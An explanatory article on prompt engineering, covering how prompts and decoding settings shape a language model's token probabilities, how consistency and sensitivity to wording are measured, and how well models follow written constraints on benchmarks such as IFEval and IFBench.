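# Prompting Methods for Controlling Language Model Output and Their Limits on Consistency

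## What does a prompt do to a language model?

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it generates output. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People control a model's output mainly by changing the prompt. They give it instructions, show it examples of the output they want, ask it to reason step by step, or set a tone for it to continue. This is called prompt engineering, and much of its appeal is that it takes effect immediately, without retraining the model.

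Prompting works unevenly. A few added words can turn a rambling answer into a table, but the same prompt may produce different answers when sent twice, and some of a model's habits recur even when the user firmly forbids them. Both the effects and the limits of prompting follow from how a model turns a prompt into text.

### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, it scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would continue the text so far.

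*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the calculation for a customer-service program that has read "refund order please". The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. An operation called attention then lets each position draw on itself and the positions before it. In one step of the example, the last position puts about 31 percent of its weight on "refund", 44 percent on "order" and 25 percent on "please". After many layers of this, the vector at the last position reflects the whole text. The model also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a candidate for the next token, it multiplies the text vector and the candidate's vector number by number, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that candidate. With a text vector of (1.0, 0.5), a candidate vector of (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, the score is 2.0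 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Training fixes the vector stored for each candidate token, but the text vector depends on the prompt. A prompt makes a token more likely by producing a text vector that lines up better with that token's stored vector, without changing anything stored in the model.

Scores can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A formula with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

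pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here, zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high.

Suppose a model is summarising a customer's complaint and has so far written "The customer is". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three tokens could come next: "upset" with a score of 2, "angry" with 1 and "requesting" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so at temperature 1 "upset" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Now the user adds an instruction to stay neutral, and it raises the score of "requesting" by 2. (A real instruction would move all the scores at once.)

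| Next token | Original prompt, temperature 1 | Original prompt, temperature 0.5 | Neutral instruction added, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| upset | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| angry | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| requesting | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The model's weights are the same in all three columns. Lowering the temperature increased the most likely token's lead, and raising it would have reduced that lead. No temperature can change which token is most likely, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The instruction made the last candidate as likely as the first, which changing the temperature cannot do.

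With "requesting" at 0.42, the model would still write "upset" or "angry" in more than half of all runs despite the instruction. To bring "requesting" up to 0.99, the prompt would have to raise its score by about 6.9 rather than 2. A prompt can make an unwanted word very unlikely but cannot rule it out, because the exponential of any number is positive and softmax therefore never gives a token a probability of zero.

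### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the step that chooses a token from the model's probabilities. The simplest version, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which assigns each token a range between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability. Under the original prompt at temperature 1, "upset" occupies the range from 0 to 0.67, "angry" the range from 0.67 to 0.91, and "requesting" the rest. The program draws a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.70 gives "angry".

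How much a prompt appears to matter depends on the decoding method. With sampling, each increase in the score of "requesting" makes the word somewhat more frequent. With greedy decoding, an increase of 1.9 changes nothing because "upset" still has the highest score, but an increase of 2.1 changes the output every time. Greedy decoding is often called temperature zero because probability concentrates on the top token as the temperature approaches zero. In principle, it gives the same output on every run, though in practice the output can vary because of the hardware and the way companies serve their models.

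Two common refinements cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this set grows when the probabilities are flat and shrinks when they are peaked. With p at 0.9, the original prompt leaves only "upset" and "angry" in the set, so "requesting" cannot appear. With the neutral instruction, the set includes all three. Decoding can therefore rule a token out completely, which a prompt cannot do, but it does so without regard to meaning. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, notes that temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how widely the decoder samples from probabilities the model has already computed.

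After the decoder chooses a token, the program appends it to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the decoder picks a special stop token or, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, the text reaches a maximum length. Each choice therefore affects the scores that follow. If the decoder draws "angry", the model next scores continuations of "The customer is angry", and the summary is already no longer neutral. Small risks also add up over a long text. If a prompt kept each token within bounds with probability 0.99, and the steps were independent, a forty-token summary would stay within bounds throughout only about 67 percent of the time. The steps are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why a prompt that strongly influences every token can still leave a noticeable failure rate for the whole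 text. Even for a text of just twenty tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences.

Users of the strongest current models have mostly lost the decoding controls. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering, which its top model, GPT-6 Astra, always does. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic likewise tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. The companies choose how these models decode, so users rely more on the prompt to control output than they did a few years ago.

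### Weights, prompt and decoding

A model's weights are the stored numbers that turn a text into scores. A company sets them in initial training, where the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and then adjusts them in post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The output depends on the weights, the prompt, and the decoding. Sending a prompt doesn't change the weights or the decoding.

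A model's weights give it tendencies that exist before it receives a prompt, which we can call the training prior. In the example above, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 represent the prior, and the extra 2 represents the instruction's contribution. This division is a simplification, since the model computes one set of scores from the whole text. The stronger the prior, the more a prompt has to change the scores to overcome it. In the same guide, OpenAI describes part of GPT-6 Astra's prior. The model tends toward detailed answers with lists, tables and other formatting, and may repeat certain phrases across sessions. To counter this, OpenAI provides instructions that ask for plain paragraphs and name the phrases to avoid. These instructions have to accompany every request because they don't change the weights.

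A developer who wants to remove the habit must change the model's weights through further training, called fine-tuning. *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026) compares fine-tuning, prompting and decoding settings as ways to control output. It reports that fine-tuning gives more consistent results than prompting but requires more computation and data. Decoding settings can enforce some limits on words and length, but they are poor at controlling diffuse qualities such as tone or the order of an argument. Prompting can influence more aspects of the output than decoding settings can, and it is the most flexible of the three methods.

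### Many messages, one sequence

A prompt usually contains much more than the message the user has just typed into a chat window. A developer who builds a product on a model places instructions ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight. Anthropic calls these instructions the system prompt, and OpenAI's current format puts them in a developer message. In a sample request in Microsoft's documentation, the developer message "You are a helpful assistant." is followed by a user message that asks for advice on writing a first Python program interface. The prompt also includes the model's own earlier replies, documents that the software has looked up, and the results of any tools the model has used.

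All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The system prompt shifts the scores in the same way as a user's message does, and any extra authority it has comes from post-training, in which the model learns to treat the markers differently. According to Anthropic's guide, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if a developer edits the system prompt or an earlier message partway through a conversation and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after that point, because that reasoning is valid only for the exact text that came before it in the sequence.

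The sequence a model reads can now be very long, up to a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and most of it may be text that nobody wrote as a prompt. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* therefore uses "prompt engineering" for writing instructions and "context engineering" for managing everything the model reads. The distinction is useful to people who build software, but the model processes all of this text as one sequence, and all of it is a prompt in the broad sense of the word.

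### One task, four prompts

One example task is to summarise this complaint in two neutral sentences: "I ordered a kettle on 3 May and it arrived cracked. I have emailed three times and nobody answers. What a joke of a company. I want my money back."

The obvious way to prompt a language model is to give it an instruction, such as "Summarise the complaint below in two sentences. Use neutral language and leave out insults." A prompt like this, which describes the task but gives no worked examples, is called zero-shot.

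A few-shot prompt gives the model examples of the task instead of a description. It might begin with an old complaint, "Third cancelled train this week. Useless!", followed by its summary, "A passenger reports three cancelled trains in one week. The passenger is dissatisfied with the service." One or two more such pairs follow, then a new complaint about a kettle, then the word "Summary". The prompt contains no instruction to write two sentences or use a neutral tone, so the model has to infer both from the examples. It could just as easily infer an accidental pattern, such as starting with "A passenger".

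In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model for intermediate work before the answer: "List what happened, what the customer wants, and any words that only express anger. Then write a two-sentence neutral summary without those words." Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the scores for the summary's tokens depend on the list. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, do something similar without being asked.

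Style priming sets the voice of a model's output. The prompt can assign a role ("You write entries for an ombudsman's case register") or supply opening words such as "The complainant reports that". Text that continues from those words is likely to stay dry and factual, but they don't limit the summary to two sentences, so a style prime alone covers only half the task. Developers could once put such opening words into the model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if they try, and Anthropic advises them to use instructions in the system prompt instead.

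People mix these freely. A system prompt for a complaints department could contain a role, a page of instructions and five sample summaries.

### How prompting became a method

Prompting became a method in its own right with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on examples of each new task. Brown et al. (2020), in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights unchanged and specified every task only in text. They tried each task with an instruction only, with one example, and with as many examples as the model could take in, typically 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included a few examples than when it included none, which suggested that larger models were better at using them. Sahoo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering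 in Large Language Models*, trace zero-shot prompting to 2019 and chain-of-thought prompting to 2022, and count more than 29 techniques.

There is no agreed way to classify prompting techniques. Sahoo and colleagues group them by application, such as reasoning or reducing false statements. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey for ordinary users, groups them by the user's task, separating organisational work like translation from innovative work like coding. Zaib and Alhazmi call zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and role prompting foundational, and treat most other techniques as adaptations to particular tasks or as extensions that add search and planning. Their foundational group is close to the four methods above, except that style priming includes sample texts and opening words as well as roles. Some techniques in these classifications are only partly prompting. Self-consistency, for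 example, has the model answer the same chain-of-thought prompt several times and keeps the most common answer, so the gain comes from repeated sampling and counting.

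## How is consistency measured, and how much does wording matter?

A model can answer a prompt the same way every time and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a company uses a model to sort complaints and sends it a complaint about a kettle ten times with the prompt "Is this complaint urgent or routine? Answer in one word." The model writes "urgent" every time. A colleague rewords the prompt as "In one word, would you call this complaint routine or urgent?" and gets "routine" all ten times.

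### Three measures that come apart

Run-to-run consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when the identical prompt is repeated. In the example, it is 100 percent for both prompts. Wording consistency is how often the model gives the same answer to prompts that have the same meaning but different wording or layout, and here it is zero. Compliance rate is the share of outputs that follow a stated instruction. The instruction was to answer in one word, so compliance is 100 percent, and would be even if the model picked one of the two words at random. A model that wrote "Urgent, because nobody has replied" every time would have 100 percent run-to-run consistency but zero compliance. A model can also score 100 percent on all three measures and still be wrong about the complaint.

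Psychologists make the same distinction when they assess questionnaires. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies their terms to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency when the same instrument is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across versions that ought to measure the same thing. In one of Lin's examples, GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of the preferences reversed when other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

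Differences caused by random sampling can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose two wordings of a prompt each give "urgent" with probability 0.8 and "routine" with probability 0.2. Two runs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whether they use the same wording or different ones. Outputs from the two wordings therefore differ 32 percent of the time even though the wording has no effect. A fair test compares agreement between wordings with agreement between repeated runs of the same wording, or uses greedy decoding to remove most of the randomness.

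Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found the pattern of the opening example in a scientific task. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of statistics on how strongly each gene's activity differed between two conditions. The models had to pick out or rank genes using only the table, and Riasat ran each prompt ten times. Riasat compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Repeated runs of a prompt gave nearly identical lists. But when Riasat worded the request for a top 20 in two different ways, the index was 1.00 for Claude (all 20 genes shared), 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 shared) and 0.08 for Gemini (three shared).

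Riasat acknowledges that the two wordings were not quite equivalent. One emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size, and a gene can have a large effect with weak evidence behind it. Gemini may have responded to a real difference between the requests that Claude ignored. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, offer a way to check this by measuring the direction of a change as well as its size. In one of their experiments, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, under prompts that stress one of these relations. They measure how often the label changes and, separately, whether it moves towards the stressed relation. A user would want a prompt to cause changes in that direction, but the Jaccard index records only the size of a change.

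Claude's perfect consistency score does not mean its answers were correct. When asked for all genes below a strict significance threshold, it found none of the right ones. In another test, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

### Scores for sensitivity to wording

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best prompt minus its accuracy with the worst. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used it to study the effect of formatting alone, including separators, capital letters and spacing. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites this figure and a gap of 45 points for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Both figures are for old models, and the 76-point gap is the most extreme case rather than a typical one. The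 spread tends to grow with the number of formats a researcher tries, because a new format can widen the range but never narrow it.

Spread can also miss changes in individual answers. Two prompts that each get 80 of 100 questions right have a spread of zero, even if they fail on different questions. In the worst case, they share no errors, and switching prompts changes whether the model is right on 40 questions.

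Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, therefore score each input separately. They rephrase the task many times, record which category the model chooses each time, and compute the sensitivity for that input:

S = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

Here p(y) is the average probability of category y across the rephrasings, and C is the number of categories. When the model gives one answer per rephrasing, p(y) is the share of rephrasings that produced y. S is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same answer and 1 if the answers split evenly over all categories. Computing S doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

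Say a model sorts complaints into three categories under ten rephrasings of the task, and both of these complaints really ask for a refund:

| | Refund | Repair | Information | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Second complaint | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.94 |

For the first complaint, the sum is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Dividing by ln 3 (1.10) gives 0.46. Wording consistency, the share of pairs of rephrasings that agree, is 29 out of 45, or 0.64.

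Errica and colleagues also define a score called consistency, which compares two inputs of the same true category: 1 − ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, where p and q are the shares for the two inputs. For the two complaints this is 1 − ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.7. This score differs from wording consistency, because a model whose answers change with the wording could still score a perfect 1 if they were split in the same proportions for every complaint. The score helps a developer locate the fault. If rephrasing causes the same mistakes on all refund requests, the prompt probably needs work, whereas different mistakes on each request suggest a fault in the model.

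Llama 3 70B, run at temperature zero with 30 versions of each task description, had a sensitivity to wording of 0.157 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Adding detailed descriptions of the categories raised the sensitivity to 0.213. Adding one example per category instead lowered it to 0.048 and raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.82. Low sensitivity didn't always mean good answers. On a test with seven scientific fields as categories, the model's sensitivity was only 0.043 but its F1 score was 0.63, so it must have repeated many of its errors when the task was reworded.

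### How large are the effects?

Some of the largest recent figures for the effect of wording come from changing a single character. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a few worked examples before each question and varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. The table shows some of the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to mathematics.

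| Separator | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ! | 48.0 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Line break | 52.0 | 80.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| @ | 41.6 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 78.6 |
| ? | 34.1 | 66.3 | 43.9 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Mean of all 30 | 39.8 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 43.4 | 69.3 |
| Spread over all 30 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator between examples in the prompt. They trace part of the effect to attention. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, separating the examples with a line break instead of a space raised the attention score of the correct entry by 25 percent. They recommend naming the separator in the prompt. Adding one sentence to do this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on a test of everyday knowledge from 29.9 to 57.8.

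A few low-scoring separators account for much of these spreads. GPT-4o scored between 65 and 79 with 27 of the 30 separators, and its spread of 45.6 points comes mainly from the question mark. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, varied whole instructions instead. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had one model write ten new versions of each, two for each of five kinds of change: paraphrase, irrelevant background, a different style, vaguer wording, and typing errors. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they then computed the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores.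 Instructions with higher means had smaller deviations, and the best-fitting line was

mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70. An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 thus has a predicted mean of 88, and one with a deviation of 15 a predicted mean of 77.

This pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a scaling law, supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that good prompts are inherently robust. Scores can't exceed 100, so they have little room to vary when an instruction's mean is near the top. The judge also saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the whole scale and give different scores even for subtle differences, which builds some variation into the result. Finally, the judge scored answers to vaguer instructions against the original instruction, even though a vaguer instruction is a different request.

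The measured effects are smaller in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection. Swapping medical terms for synonyms lowered the rate of valid responses from 98–99 percent to about 96 percent, and changing the sentence structure lowered it to 93–95 percent. Among valid responses, the compliance rate fell by similar amounts. The largest drop was from 97.5 to 90.1 percent, for the medical model BioBERT.

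Alkaeed calls such unpredictability unacceptable in healthcare and gives an example in which reordering a sentence changed a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs. One such error could matter a great deal to a patient, but the average effect of rewording was far milder than the warning implies. With 100 questions, a rate of 95 percent has a margin of error of about four points, so the drop from synonyms could be mostly chance. Some of the substitutions were also poor, such as replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". However, the study may have missed some inconsistencies, because it relied partly on text-similarity scores, which Alkaeed admits can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

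### Why can a paraphrase change the answer?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect of wording by treating the model as a mathematical function. Its input is the vector h that represents the prompt at a given layer, and its output is the log probability of one particular next token, such as the letter of the correct answer. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁. If the function gives the same output for both, the paraphrase doesn't change that token's probability.

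For a function of one variable, a standard way to estimate the output at a nearby point is to multiply the slope by the distance moved. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. With vectors, the slope becomes a gradient g, a list of how strongly the output responds to each number in h₀, and the distance becomes the difference Δh = h₁ − h₀. The change in log probability is then approximately

Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

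where the dot is the same sum of products that gives a candidate token its score. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a sum can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so within this approximation

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

If g = (0.6, −0.8) and Δh = (0.5, 0.5), the estimated change is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which multiplies the token's probability by about 0.90. The vectors' lengths are 1 and 0.71, so the limit is their product, 0.71, or about seven times the size of the estimated change. A paraphrase is guaranteed to be harmless only if this limit is close to zero, which requires a small gradient g or a small difference Δh.

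Liu and Chu measured the distance between the vectors of equivalent prompts and the length of the gradient at each layer of 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for each question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not fast enough to keep the limit from rising. They argue that language models fail to bring prompts with the same meaning closer together, as the middle layers of an image classifier do with pictures of the same class. Typing errors moved the vectors further apart than stray spaces and punctuation did, and those usually had a larger effect than synonyms.

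They also replaced one prompt's vector with that of the equivalent prompt partway through the layers, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, which is a factor of 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 at three quarters, which is a factor of about 2.

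The experiment confirms that differences between the vectors carry the wording effect, but this is unsurprising, since replacing one prompt's vector with the other's should bring the outputs closer. The mathematical argument is weaker. A high limit allows a large change but does not mean one occurs, and a first-order expansion is reliable only for small distances, which 70 probably isn't. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and part of its growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. Liu and Chu usefully describe where wording effects arise in small models, but they do not yet explain why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart.

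### Is sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers mark answers. Many studies compare the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers and treat the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct option is", no letter is a likely first token, and the ranking of the letters may not match the answer the model would have written. Other studies search the written answer for a fixed pattern and mark the answer wrong if the pattern is missing.

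Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers both in the traditional way and with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark where traditional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

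This is a serious problem for the separator study. Su and colleagues scored the open models by probabilities and GPT-4o by pattern matching, using a new pattern because the standard one failed to extract its answers properly. The new pattern may have missed answers too, which could explain some of GPT-4o's collapse with the question mark. This also affects Liu and Chu, who track the probability of the answer letter as the next token. Some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a model might reasonably start a sentence before giving the letter. The problem matters much less for Riasat, who compared a model's lists with each other and needed no answer key, and for Xie and colleagues, who already used a judge.

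Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and the results suggest that their objection holds only in part. Correctness was the same under every template for 86 percent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, 68 percent in mathematics, and 52 percent in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Over all six benchmarks, the figure was 73 percent. So for roughly one question in four, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The answers themselves may have changed more often, because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

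Hua and colleagues take the 73 percent as further evidence of stability, but it is compatible with a standard deviation of 0.005 only because gains and losses cancel out over many questions. That doesn't help someone who asks a model a single question. Their objection holds for average accuracy and model rankings, which were far more stable than earlier work suggested, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Rigid scoring is also sometimes appropriate. If a company's software expects a single letter, "The correct option is B" is a failure, and a prompt that produces it has a low compliance rate however much the model knows.

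Sadrieh's results also suggest that the effect of wording depends on the question. Across four models, a template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. On average, 54 percent of the variation in per-example results came from the interaction between the template and the example, so a wording that helped with one question hurt with another.

### Searching for a better prompt

One remedy is to have software search for a good wording. An optimiser repeatedly changes a prompt, tests the changes on tasks with known answers and keeps those that work. Sadrieh describes several such methods. COPLE replaces words one at a time, in an order based on how much they influence the results. BATprompt adds disturbances to the input and has the model revise its prompt until it works despite them. GEPA, from 2025, has a language model read records of earlier attempts, work out what went wrong and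 rewrite the instructions. It keeps several candidate prompts that each do best on some of the tasks, rather than only the one with the highest average.

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler kind of automatic rewriting. Their program adds specialist terms and explicit directions to a prompt, such as "provide a step-by-step derivation". The table shows the judge's scores over 2,000 samples per task.

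| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The answers became more uniform in every task, but in creative writing and health they also became worse on average. The answers vary less partly because the program narrows the request by making choices that the user had left open. In one example, the user asked for a function that sorts a list, and the program rewrote the request to name the QuickSort algorithm.

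A search can find the wording that works best on average across questions, but it can't do much about the interaction Sadrieh measured, where the best wording differs from question to question. The search also needs repeating when the task changes.

Whether an optimised prompt carries over to another model depends on what the optimiser changed. In the separator table, the exclamation mark is the best or second-best choice for all four open models but the third-worst of 30 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's best choice, "@", is only slightly better than average for the open models. The question mark is bad for every model. These results suggest that bad separators carry over more reliably than good ones, though GPT-4o's scores came from a different marking method. Instructions that supply missing information may well carry over better than punctuation, but a developer who switches models has to test either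 kind of change again.

### Training models to ignore wording

The other remedy changes the model's weights so that wording matters less. The basic method is to fine-tune the model on several phrasings of every task instead of one. Each phrasing produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the weights, and the usual procedure averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57 percent of the weights, at least two phrasings produced corrections in opposite directions, and that averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total correction.

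Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES reduces this conflict. It drops the smallest corrections, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the corrections in that direction. If four phrasings produce corrections of +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 for one weight, the ordinary average is 0.1, while Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.5 and gives 0.3. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops corrections at random instead of by size and scales up the rest to compensate.

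In models where training adjusted all the weights, Sadrieh's two methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Plain training on many phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation. Two more elaborate approaches, which penalise a model for giving different outputs or forming different internal vectors for equivalent prompts, did worse than both plain training on many phrasings and Sadrieh's methods. Sadrieh attributes this to gains on the training data that did not carry over to the test data.

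Training on varied formatting does not guarantee robustness to formatting either. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B once with the usual line breaks and once with random separators. Across the 30 separators, MMLU scores had a spread of 1.2 points for the model trained with line breaks and 2.2 points for the model trained with random separators, which also scored lower throughout.

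## How well do models follow written instructions?

A model that has had only its initial training continues an instruction as text rather than treating it as a task. After "Summarise the complaint below in two sentences", it might write "Then suggest how the company should reply", because instructions like the first often appear in lists of exercises. Post-training makes a summary the more likely continuation.

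### From predicting text to following instructions

Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, in which people write instructions and good responses to them. The model learns to predict those responses just as it learned to predict other text. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or software score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

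Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes early results from training models to follow instructions. Researchers fine-tuned FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (stored numbers), on more than 60 tasks worded as instructions. FLAN then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types it had not trained on. OpenAI's InstructGPT went through both training stages, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

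Nobody can train a model on every instruction users might write, so how well it follows a new one depends on how well its training generalises. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary requests with added constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program checked them, and training raised the probability of answers that passed. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval, which tests types of constraint included in the training. On IFBench, which tests other types, it rose from 25.5 to 44.6 percent, so the training carried over to unfamiliar constraints, but the model still failed on most of them.

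Models can be worse at following a numerical limit when it falls outside the range they were trained on. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of, say, 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than when they trained it on the tested range or a wider one.

This kind of training can also lower the quality of a model's answers. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models with this extra training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

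The effect of an instruction comes from a model's training, so the same words can work differently in the next version. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* warns that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 did, and advises users to reread old instructions such as "be brief".

### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, from 2023, was the first widely used test of precise instruction following. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. A short program checks whether each answer complies. Leading models now score close to 100 percent, partly because developers trained for the test. Nemotron-4 340B, for example, was trained on data generated from IFEval's own list of constraints.

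IFBench combines 58 new types of constraint with real user requests. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. When the test appeared in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3 percent.

Models with similar general ability can score very differently on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the test, reported in May that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 percent, while three leading Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, nearly matched GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' broader index of ability. An employee of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that companies focus on training models for coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following.

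Newer tests make the constraints harder to combine. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation of four to ten user messages and checks whether the final answer meets them all. It includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve at least once in eight attempts. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4 percent, and the average was 25.1 percent. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, but with three constraints, most models kept only about a third of the pass rate they had with one. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of one model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. The comparison leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

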